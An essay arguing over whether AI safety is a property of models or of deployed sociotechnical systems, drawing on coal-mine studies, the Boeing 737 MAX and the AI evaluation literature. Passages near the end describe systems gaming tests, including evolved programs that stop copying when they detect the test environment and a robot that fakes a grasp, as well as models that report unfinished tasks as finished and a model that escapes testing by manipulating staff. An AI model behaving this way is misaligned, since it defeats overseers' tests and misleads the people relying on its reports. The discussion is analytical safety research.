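# Why the Impact of AI Depends on Deployment and Use as well as Model Capability

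## Background: models, deployed systems and what is tested before release

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) helps or harms people depends partly on the trained model and partly on where and how people use it. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beneath a photograph of a skunk but may amount to harassment beneath a photograph of a group of people. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that a risk can come from the combination of a caption and a picture. If a model produced that caption for both photographs, a tester who read only the text would have to give it the same mark both times, while one who also saw the pictures would catch the difference. But many of the factors that determine harm are further removed from the model than a picture is, such as who reads an answer, what they already know and whether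 anyone checks it before acting on it.

A *model* is the trained network alone. A *deployed system* is a model in use, together with its software, settings, permissions, users, operators and surrounding institution. Suppose a hospital and a marketing agency rent the same model. The hospital gives it access to patient records and has a doctor approve every letter it drafts, while the agency lets it post directly to the web. These are two deployed systems that use one model. A mistake that the doctor would remove from a letter would be published by the agency's system.

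*Capability* is what a model can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do in given conditions. A model may be able to write a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password) and still refuse nearly every request for one. A tester measures the capability by working hard to get round the refusals, and the propensity by making ordinary requests and counting how often the model writes the email. Because propensity depends on conditions, a full description of a model's propensities has to include something about its surroundings.

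Researchers use the term "AI system" in different ways. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reserve it for a model placed in an application, which is close to a deployed system. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, use it for a trained model that is ready for someone to build into a product, perhaps with further training for a particular purpose and some filters on its inputs and outputs. Their definition is much closer to the model because it leaves out users and institutions. A year later, Rauh and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, widened the term to include finished applications. Readers who see the sentence "the AI system is unsafe" therefore have to check which meaning its author intended.

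### The weak form and the strong form

The claim that safety and impact are properties of deployed AI systems has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that capability alone is not enough to predict impact. Even someone who knew all of a model's test scores would need to know about the users, the software and the institution to forecast the model's effect on a hospital's error rate or a firm's output. This is hard to deny, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the setting shifts outcomes by a few per cent or turns a benefit into a harm. Evidence for the weak form comes from cases in which researchers keep the model the same, change something around it and see the outcome change. Test scores that predicted real outcomes well across many settings would count against it.

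*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defends a strong form of the view that AI's impact depends on deployment and use. It argues that safety is not a property of models at all, so no one can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and for what.

The weak form can be true while the strong form is false. A study finding that one model helps experts but misleads beginners would support the weak form. It would leave open whether a different model would have misled the beginners less, in which case the model itself would also affect people's safety. The best evidence against the strong form is therefore harm that a model causes across different settings, or harm that stops when engineers retrain the model and change nothing else. A defender of the strong form could correctly reply that even such a model causes harm only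 when it is used in some setting, but the disagreement would then be mostly about wording. The evidence would still show that testing and changing models is a good way to prevent harm, which is the practical question.

### Coal mines and the word "sociotechnical"

The argument is older than AI, and its vocabulary comes from studies of British coal mining. A *sociotechnical* view treats people, organisations and technology as one system whose results come from their interaction. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, dates the concept to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations, began the first of several field projects in the mines. The government had recently nationalised the industry, and the country needed cheap coal to rebuild after the war. Mine operators were bringing in more machinery, but productivity was not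 keeping pace. Absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and men were leaving for factory jobs.

The founding article, Trist and Bamforth's *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951), came out two years later and described how mechanisation had changed the work. Eric Trist was a researcher at the institute and Ken Bamforth a former miner. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the article, explains that under the older "hand-got" method, small teams dug coal from short faces, worked close together and did every task themselves. The longwall method used machinery along one very long face and separated the men by distance and shift. According to Trist's later history, managers also split the work into single-task jobs, each done by one man, and gave coordination to supervisors, whose control became coercive.

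A later comparison in the Durham coalfield shows most clearly why this held output down. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues studied two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. Both ran a daily cycle over three shifts. One crew undercut the coal, another shovelled it out and propped the roof, and a third moved the conveyor forward for the next day. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with a single task and its own pay arrangement. On the other face, 41 men formed one group, shared one wage equally and rotated through the tasks and shifts on a plan they had drawn up themselves.

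The 14 groups made work for one another. The cutters were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers cared about tons shovelled and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hinder the men who had to move them. Nobody objected to the extra work, because management paid for it. The men on the conventional face spent 32 per cent of their time on activity outside the main cycle, and the researchers estimated that 25 of those 32 percentage points were work that one group had created for another.

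| | 14 separate groups | One shared group |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential, before allowing for haulage | 67% | 95% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Face time spent outside the main cycle | 32% | under 1% |

This comparison covered two coal faces, and the men were not randomly assigned to them. The conventional face also had less effective haulage, only partly because of how the men worked. The figures also cannot separate the effect of working as one group from the effect of sharing one wage. That last weakness matters less here, because pay is part of the organisation and neither explanation involves the cutting machines. An engineer who inspected only those machines would have found no reason to expect such different results.

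The coal industry's own managers made something like that engineer's mistake, if Trist's account is right. In the East Midlands, a manager named W. V. Sheppard combined a new cutting and loading machine with self-run groups of 20 to 25 men, and productivity was consistently high. A new divisional chairman then took over, and he and his colleagues saw the scheme purely as a trial of the machine. They thought a rival machine was more promising and dropped the whole project, and the conventional system was back within a year or two. Trist had a stake in the project, so this is one side of the story. He thought that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on the fit between people and equipment, which is closer to the weak form than to the strong one.

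Machine learning took up the word "sociotechnical" largely through research on fairness. Weidinger and colleagues cite sociotechnical work on computer systems from as early as 1996, but they cite *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and co-authors, for the claim that AI systems are themselves sociotechnical because they need both people and machines to work as intended. Rauh and colleagues cite the same paper to warn that evaluators widely assume they can judge a system outside its context, and that a test built for one context can mislead in another.

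Researchers built the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) Winogender and WinoBias to test a narrow language task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly use them to measure social bias in large models. But the benchmarks record only how a model links gender with occupation, so they do not measure bias about age, religion, disability or class. Measuring bias this way is common beyond these two benchmarks. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, and 23 per cent of them measured bias through associations between binary gender and occupation.

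### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues, all of them at Google DeepMind, turned the sociotechnical idea into a scheme for testing. They also drew on system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in the interactions of a whole system as well as in failed parts. Their scheme has three layers, and each takes in more of the context than the one before:

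- A *capability evaluation* tests what a model or AI product can do or will output, apart from its real users and setting.
- A *human interaction evaluation* tests what happens when people use the system.
- A *systemic impact evaluation* measures effects on institutions, markets or society.

Their worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, testers estimate how likely the model is to produce false statements, for instance by asking it factual questions and scoring the answers. These scores don't show whether people will believe the statements. That depends on who is using the product, the context, and product details such as whether synthetic content is clearly labelled, so at the human interaction layer researchers study real people using the outputs. At the systemic layer, the concern is damage to public knowledge and to trust in shared media, which depends on how people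 in a society expect to share information and whether it has authoritative institutions that check facts.

Tests of a model's capabilities and of how people respond to its output can miss wider social effects. In 2023 an AI-generated image circulated widely on Twitter, several news outlets falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market dipped briefly. Weidinger and colleagues list this as an example of misinformation harm. A capability test could have established that image generators make convincing pictures of explosions, and an experiment with viewers could have estimated how many would mistake such a picture for a photograph. Neither would have predicted that newsrooms would run the story before confirming it, or that traders would sell on the news.

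Good results at one layer need not mean good results at the next. A model that seldom makes factual errors could conceivably mislead more people than one that often makes them, if its readers stop checking, though this is a conjecture that only a study with readers could settle. Weidinger and colleagues do expect some carry-over between layers. They treat capability results as an early indicator of later harm, and call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". This closely matches the wording of the weak form of the claim. They do not assert the strong form, which would fit poorly with a framework that keeps the model as one of its three targets.

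The boundaries between the layers are gradual. In adversarial testing, for example, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers can record what they managed to extract, which is a capability evaluation, or how much effort it took, which indicates the friction a malicious user would meet and so belongs to human interaction. Society also influences the model, since the people whom developers hire to label training data bring their own opinions and backgrounds to the task. The model is therefore not fully self-contained, although for most purposes it can still be identified and tested separately.

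Evaluators can work at all three layers at once, but different groups are suited to different parts of the work. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) describes a rough division of labour in which model developers are well placed to test capabilities, application developers and designated public authorities can examine how features work for different groups of users, and wider public bodies can assess effects on society and the economy. Developers can readily test a model's capabilities before release, but some systemic effects appear only once a great many people use a system. Until then, evaluators of those effects must rely mostly on forecasts and experience with comparable technologies.

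### What published evaluations cover

Published safety evaluations also focus heavily on capability. Weidinger and Isaac reported in October 2023 that 85.6 per cent of the safety evaluations in their survey tested capability, 9.1 per cent tested human interaction and 5.3 per cent tested systemic impact. How far these figures show that the field neglects deployment depends on what the researchers counted.

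The DeepMind paper pooled every relevant benchmark and evaluation method known to its authors and reviewers up to 10 October 2023. To be included, a paper or online report had to contain an evaluation, meaning either a set of inputs with a metric or the use of a method such as a user study, and had to apply it to generative AI. The DeepMind paper then classified each entry by the kind of output tested, the kind of harm and the layer. The percentages are therefore shares of published methods that one group of researchers knew about. They don't measure how often anyone ran each test, how much money or effort went into it, or what companies did in private. A benchmark that takes an hour to run and a year-long field study count the same. The right shares are also unclear, since one good field study may be worth many benchmarks and the framework doesn't imply that each layer should have a third.

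A more systematic search by Rauh and colleagues, published in 2024, found a similar pattern. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science, the websites of AI policy organisations and developers' technical documents, followed citations and invited submissions from other researchers. They found more than 200 evaluations, all in English and published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and most examined the model's outputs in isolation. Studies of people or of wider effects were more common where the subject was the economy, the environment or human autonomy, which are hard to study through model outputs alone. Rauh and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to habit, because AI practitioners know and prefer automated benchmarks. Access also matters, since an outsider can send questions to a commercial model over the internet but usually cannot see its filters or training data.

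Both counts stop in 2023, which makes them old for this field. The most substantial recent review, by Reuel and colleagues, looked instead at how fully anyone reports on the social impact of models. It appeared in November 2025 and then at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 sources from after release, most of them by third parties. They scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with too little detail about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

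Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and third parties' evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from how the sources were sampled. The researchers searched for third-party work topic by topic, so an outside group with nothing to report on bias was left out of the bias average, while a developer that did not report on it scored zero. The gap is wide enough that sampling is unlikely to explain all of it. The sampling of third parties also cannot explain the decline within developers' own reports. Reports released with models averaged 2.25 on environmental impact in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias declined less steadily, with the average falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rising to 1.09 in the next, based on a small number of models.

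Ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers help to explain the decline. One interviewee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they help product adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Outsiders make up for some of this by evaluating bias and sensitive content themselves, but they cannot work out a data centre's power use or a content moderator's wages unless the company discloses some information.

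These findings do not update the 2023 percentages. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on deployment, such as changes in trust or inequality, and kept to topics that a developer can often assess without knowing the application. They also excluded the joint evaluations that some developers carry out with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because those cover other dangers, such as biosecurity. They scored whether developers reported an evaluation and in how much detail, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would score badly. The review does show that the imbalance of 2023 is only part of the problem. Even on questions about the model itself, which developers are best placed to answer, someone deciding whether to adopt it will often find little in the release documents about its social effects, and on some topics less than they would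 have found a few years ago.

### Duties on models and duties on uses

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from their uses. It treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, must document them and pass information to the firms that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, test it adversarially and report serious incidents. Reuel and colleagues point to Article 51, under which benchmarks help to identify such models. High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or marking students' work, carry other duties. These fall on the system's supplier and partly on the organisation that uses it, which must, for example, assign competent people to oversee it. An employer who starts to rank applicants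 with a general-purpose model can therefore trigger the high-risk duties without any change to the model itself. This arrangement is consistent with the weak form of the claim but fits poorly with the strong form, because legislators also gave the providers of some models duties that apply whatever is built with them.

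## The argument that safety belongs to the whole system

Two arguments support the claim that safety is a property of deployed systems. Engineers who study accidents in aircraft, power stations and medical equipment argue that parts that each work correctly can still cause an accident when they interact. Computer scientists who study the misuse of AI argue that a model lacks the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. People often cite these arguments together, but the two rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

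### Accidents in which the parts meet their specifications

The engineering argument owes most to Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her central claim that safety is "a system property, not a component property". The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

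1. Engineers test a part by comparing its behaviour with a specification, which sets out what the part should do under stated conditions.
2. Every specification rests on assumptions about the other parts, the operators and the surroundings.
3. If one of those assumptions is false, every part can meet its specification and the parts can still cause an accident together.
4. Good test results for the parts therefore cannot establish that the whole is safe.

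Leveson told *Control*, a trade magazine for process engineers, that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed".

The Boeing 737 MAX comes close to such a case. Boeing gave the aircraft MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this software. The company argued to regulators that the software's successful performance in a military plane, the KC-46 tanker, was enough evidence. But the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, while the MAX version acted on one. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and its safety analysis assumed that crews would quickly recognise an unwanted push and stop it with a procedure they already knew.

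The sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off on a flight from Indonesia in October 2018 and another from Ethiopia in March 2019. Each time, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to pull it up and several alarms went off at once. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

MCAS did what its designers had specified, so a test against the specification would have passed it. A sensor did fail, but sensors fail often enough for designers to plan for it, as the tanker's second sensor shows. The false reading led to a crash because the software acted on it without a cross-check and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. MCAS's good record in the tanker was poor evidence of how it would perform in an airliner with one sensor and different crews. An AI developer who tests a model in one product and relies on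 the result for another takes the same kind of risk.

Leveson's method for finding such combinations in advance is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains that the method treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst draws the system as a set of levels, such as regulator, manufacturer, airline, crew and flight software, in which each level acts on the one below and receives feedback from it. The analyst then looks for hazards, meaning states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and works out which wrong action or missing feedback could produce them. On the MAX, this analysis might have shown that the software had no second reading to check against and that the crew had no clear signal that MCAS was acting. The preferred remedy is a redesign that eliminates the hazard.

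Kroll and colleagues apply this thinking to AI. They treat a model's scores for accuracy, bias, robustness and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) as properties of a component. They consider good scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. The "AUC" in their title is the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model separates one kind of case from another. They argue that a system can be unsafe at any AUC. For example, more accurate object detection may make a surveillance system more intrusive.

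One of their AI examples is a model that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. A model could predict costs very accurately and still do this harm, because the fault lay in the match between the model and its purpose. The example therefore fits the argument well, but it also counts against it, because the developers could have repaired the fault by training the model to predict illness instead.

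The engineering argument therefore shows that testing parts is not sufficient, though people sometimes claim more for it. It does not show that the parts are irrelevant, and Kroll and colleagues themselves call the testing of components "necessary but insufficient". They open with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold, and ask why NASA launched although some engineers had warned of the danger. That is a good question about the organisation, but a better seal would also have saved the crew.

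They draw lessons such as "permanent rush culture" and "no bad news" from organisations that suffered disasters, but do not compare these with organisations that were equally rushed and secretive and had no disaster, so it is hard to know how much each trait raises the risk. They acknowledge that the absence of an accident is weak evidence of safety. They also leave open whether STAMP will work for AI, because developers train a model on examples rather than writing out its procedure step by step.

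Traditional safety engineering also sometimes allows a part to be judged on its own. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, cite a car-industry standard that allows engineers to analyse a "safety element out of context". One of the three advised on such a case, an electric motor that a car maker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone or in some other arrangement. The analysis was difficult because it had to cover every possible use, and they conclude that analysing an actual design is simpler. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so showing that it is safe in all of them would be much harder.

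### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) starts from a different problem, that a model often lacks the context needed to tell whether a request is harmful. Their main example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that language models can use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment or linked page is malicious, and the attacker doesn't need to show it to the model. A model could reliably refuse to write this email only by refusing to write emails in general, which would make it useless for legitimate marketing.

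Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an attacker can misuse a model even if its safety training has no flaws, by asking for something that looks legitimate and leaving out the rest of the plan. They think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, the specially worded requests that attackers can often use to get round refusals. A more capable model may detect misuse sooner, but it still cannot take account of a web page it has not been shown.

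Their other examples follow the same pattern. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help them would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context elsewhere. This may be more effective than spreading falsehoods. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

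Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim more than their title suggests. Their essay is mainly about misuse, in which they include students cheating on homework. They think the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents, reward hacking (a model's finding a way to score well without doing the task) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). They say it makes sense to study models when the concern is people relying too much on poor legal or medical advice. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

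They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. They corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that these images fit the rule, because a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They added that many developers refuse all requests for nude images anyway, and judged this a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing all requests for emails.

That concession weakens the argument, because it turns a claim about what a model can know into a comparison of expected harm and benefit. Suppose a share *p* of some type of request is malicious, answering a malicious one adds harm *h*, and answering a legitimate one brings benefit *b*. Refusing the whole type makes sense when *p* × *h* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *b*. For business emails, *p* is small, spam filters reduce *h*, and refusing would lose an enormous benefit. For a laboratory technique useful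 mainly for making a pathogen more dangerous, *h* may be so large that refusal is right even if only one request in many thousands is malicious. A model can then apply a sensible rule without knowing who is asking. But *p*, *h* and *b* depend on users and on society's defences, so the developer who chooses the rule still has to look beyond the model.

A deployed system can also collect some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that users verify credentials such as their institutional affiliation, while a classifier sorts the model's outputs into risk categories such as advanced virology. The system would then give a virologist at a known laboratory an answer that it would withhold from an anonymous user. The proposal is conceptual, and a person with genuine credentials could still misuse the answer. It accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's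 premise that content alone does not determine whether an answer is safe to give, and it places the safeguard in the deployed system.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also favour monitoring by companies that run models on their own servers. An investigator can review hundreds of queries from one account, which give far more information than the single request available to the model.

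### Marginal risk and expected impact

A model's dangerous answer may add little risk if a short web search would turn up the same information. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want evaluators to measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. In earlier work with a larger group of researchers, they judged the marginal risk of open models, which anyone can download and run, to be low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and substantial for intimate images made without consent.

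The cybersecurity judgement dates from early 2024 and should not be applied to newer models. Estimating marginal risk means comparing a particular model with the tools and defences of its time, so any estimate goes out of date when these change. Evaluators also need to choose the baseline carefully, because if they compare each model only with the one before, successive models could each add a little risk and together add a great deal.

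A simple formula brings these considerations together:

**Expected impact = Σ (number of uses × chance of the outcome, given the model and its context × severity) − what would have happened anyway**

Σ means summing the bracket over every kind of use. When the outcome is a harm, a positive total means the model makes things worse. Capability tests mainly help estimate the chance of the outcome, but they measure only the model's part in it.

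Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that two health services use AI to answer patients' questions about doses of medicine. An older model gets 4 per cent of answers wrong and a newer one 1 per cent. In one service, a pharmacist reads every answer and catches 95 per cent of the errors. In the other, the answers go straight to patients, who notice 20 per cent of the errors. One uncaught error in ten injures someone. Each service handles 100,000 questions a year, and without AI, patients' own mistakes would have caused 50 injuries a year in each.

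| Injuries a year (invented figures) | A pharmacist checks every answer | Answers go straight to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 4% of answers wrong | 20 (30 fewer than without AI) | 320 (270 more than without AI) |
| Newer model, 1% of answers wrong | 5 (45 fewer than without AI) | 80 (30 more than without AI) |

If the careless service has the newer model and the careful service has the older one, the newer model does more harm despite its lower error rate. It makes 1,000 errors, of which 800 get past the patients and injure 80 people. The older model makes 4,000 errors, but the pharmacist catches all but 200, and those injure 20 people.

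Within each service, though, the newer model is four times as safe, so the example supports the weak form of the claim but not the strong one. A manager who cannot afford a pharmacist should still choose the newer model, and she can learn this from a test of the model alone.

Even that conclusion assumes that the pharmacist is equally alert with both models. Suppose that after months of correct answers she catches only 75 per cent of the newer model's errors. Then 250 errors get through and injure 25 people, compared with 20 for the older model in the same service. The newer model is safer only if she still catches more than 80 per cent of its errors. If cases like this are common, the strong form becomes much more plausible, because people could no longer tell from error rates even which of two models is safer in the same setting. Only experiments with people can establish how often human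 checking deteriorates that much.

System-safety engineers have their own reason to be wary of the formula. Leveson developed STAMP partly because she doubts that anyone can know the probabilities of accidents. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations tend to multiply several small failure probabilities, often taken from a manufacturer, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. This is a fair warning about rare disasters, for which nobody has good numbers. The formula is more useful for common harms that researchers can count, and as a list of the facts any forecast needs.

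### When the model itself makes the difference

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in a May 2024 post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with some of their points but argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or setting. He says that choosing between them takes skill, and he objects to blanket statements that rule out either kind.

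Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they say that testing and aligning models is not useless. The two sides differ mainly over whether worthwhile changes to a model are rare exceptions or a normal part of safety work. O'Keefe's reply is also about where to intervene, which is a slightly different question from whether safety belongs to the model or the whole system. Fixing a flaw in a model can be worthwhile even if the model alone doesn't determine whether its use is safe.

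A model's capability matters more to safety when a harm cannot occur without it. If an attack requires a model that can find and exploit an unknown software flaw, a model that cannot do this cannot be used for that attack in any setting, whoever the users are. McDermid and colleagues describe a formal version of this reasoning, the "inability" argument, in which a developer tries to show that a model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A successful inability argument would be a safety finding about the model alone, which the strong form of the whole-system argument says is impossible.

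Developers rarely have conclusive evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers can show only that they failed to get the dangerous behaviour, and a more skilled team, or better software around the model, might succeed. McDermid and colleagues doubt that the argument can be very strong while nobody understands the models' inner workings. The argument also depends on the setting, because someone has to decide which tools and users are realistic. And although the absence of a capability can rule out a harm, its presence does not show that the harm will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a would-be bioterrorist needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to grow cells without killing them or becoming infected, and a correct answer from a model provides none of these.

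They do see a use for capability tests. They think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They would rather testers find out which attacks the newest models make possible, such as a complete hacking operation from researching the victim to hiding the traces, so that defenders have early warning. That advice makes sense only if model tests provide information about future harm.

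A model's propensities can matter even more than its capabilities, because they carry over into every product that uses it. If a model tends to report unfinished tasks as finished, a law firm, a hospital and a bank that use it will all receive false reports, and each may treat the problem as a local one. Safety engineers call this a common cause, a single fault that produces failures in many places at about the same time. In *Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop point out that a fleet of self-driving cars with a shared flaw in their decision-making does more harm than one bad driver. In the formula, a shared flaw raises the chance of harm in every term of the sum at once.

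McDermid and colleagues point out that safeguards can fail when they share a flaw with the model they are meant to check. A company may use one model to check another's work, but if both learned from the same data, they are likely to have similar limitations and may miss the same error. Extra layers of checking then protect the deployed system less than they seem to.

A defender of the strong form can correctly reply that the amount of damage still depends on the setting. A false report about a finished task matters more in an operating theatre than in a newsletter. But if the same fault appears in a thousand products and one round of retraining removes it from all of them, it would be strange to ask a thousand institutions to deal with it separately. Researchers would have to measure whether real models differ in this stable way.

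### Harm before release

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, rejects an assumption that both sides have mostly made so far, that a model does its harm after release. He describes policies under which a company develops a product, evaluates it for safety, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He says such policies suit car parts, because a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on the road. He gives two reasons why they cannot be relied on for advanced AI.

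Behaviour in testing is an unreliable guide to behaviour in use. In one experiment, a researcher studying computer programs that copied themselves and evolved wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones, but after a while the copying rate rose anyway. The programs had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop copying there. In another example, a simulated robot that people were training to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding it.

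The other reason is that AI can be dangerous during development. A model capable enough to make and carry out plans might gain access to systems outside its test environment by exploiting a hardware flaw or manipulating a staff member. Checks at release would come too late to prevent this.

In 2023 the second reason was mostly a forecast, and the examples behind the first came from small experimental programs. AI agents have since acted outside their tests and reached real computer systems, so harm before release is no longer hypothetical. Korzekwa qualified his criticism, writing that he was not an expert on product safety regulation, that he might have misunderstood some proposals, and that such rules could well be part of a good policy.

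His argument counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy, because an email scanner can't stop a model from causing damage inside the developer's own network. They could reply that their essay is about a different danger, misuse by people.

System-safety engineers have a better reply, which is that a model under test is already in use. It runs on particular machines, with certain permissions, under the supervision of particular staff. In that sense the test laboratory is a deployed system, even though it sells nothing to the public. Kroll and colleagues count training, review procedures and staff incentives as part of an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) goes further and uses Leveson's approach to analyse how people might lose control of an AI system. Korzekwa's objection therefore defeats the idea that safety begins at release,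 but not the wider idea that safety depends on the whole system.

His point about unreliable testing is a problem for every side of the argument. It weakens confidence in tests of the model alone, which is consistent with the strong form, but the cause may be the model's own tendency to behave differently when tested. A trial in a real hospital might not reveal that tendency either, if the model behaved well throughout the trial.

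### A dispute between research communities

Tests of models remain popular despite these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea that safety is a property of the model persists because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. A company could decide with confidence whether a model was safe enough to release. Researchers could work on the problem using technical methods they already know. Blame would be easy to assign, since a developer would be liable only if its model broke its safety guarantee. Kroll and colleagues add that narrow technical measures are easier to score.

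Regulators also have practical reasons to focus on models. A few companies make the most advanced ones, while the organisations that use them are far too numerous to inspect. Policymakers have also looked for a threshold in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, above which extra rules should apply. Many settled on 10²⁶ operations, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor call rather arbitrary, but officials can check whether a model exceeds it before anyone uses the model.

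Developers' incentives affect which tests they run. A developer who finds that a model gives out dangerous information can retrain it and avoid bad publicity. But if the developer builds a powerful automated hacking tool to see what the model makes possible, the test may reveal a danger that retraining can't remove, and the developer would then have to release the model knowing this. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that outsiders should lead such work.

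Some critics fault the AI safety field, meaning the researchers and funders who took up the subject largely because they worried about future, very capable AI. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Ahmed and co-authors wrote in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2024) that the field had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and did not engage with work outside its own ideology and disciplines. Kroll and colleagues quote that judgement with approval. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when these questions distract from harm in real systems today.

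Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar case against the first *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed. He objects that the report concentrates on technical remedies and that the wider debate confuses safety with the reliability of models. But he also notes that the report recommends system-safety approaches and warns that existing assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, which partly answers his objection. He complains that the executive summary omits the recommendation.

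The picture of AI safety as a closed, purely technical field also looks too simple. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on which topics belong to the field, and lists governance proposals among the subjects that safety researchers increasingly work on. The workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* grew out of a research programme that the National Science Foundation ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two funders associated with the worries about advanced AI that Kroll and colleagues dismiss. The workshop's participants, many of them from control engineering and software verification, agreed that safety depends on context. They noted that a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but can do more harm in the home of someone who needs care.

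Korzekwa gives the field's best answer. If a model might cause a catastrophe before release, or behave well until it has the chance to do otherwise, waiting for evidence from ordinary use is a poor plan. This should fit well with the system-safety tradition, which aims to find hazards before accidents happen. Kroll and colleagues set aside questions about future inventions, which does not really answer Korzekwa's point. Their argument that a firm's own rules and incentives determine whether anyone acts on a bad test result is stronger, because it applies to catastrophic risks as much as to everyday ones.

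McDermid and colleagues divide safety work into the "upstream" concerns of model developers and the "downstream" concerns of traditional safety engineers, and note that the two groups' standards are far apart. Some industries accept at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, while attempts to bypass a model's refusals have succeeded tens of times in a hundred. The researchers add that whether such a failure rate is tolerable depends on what people use the model for.

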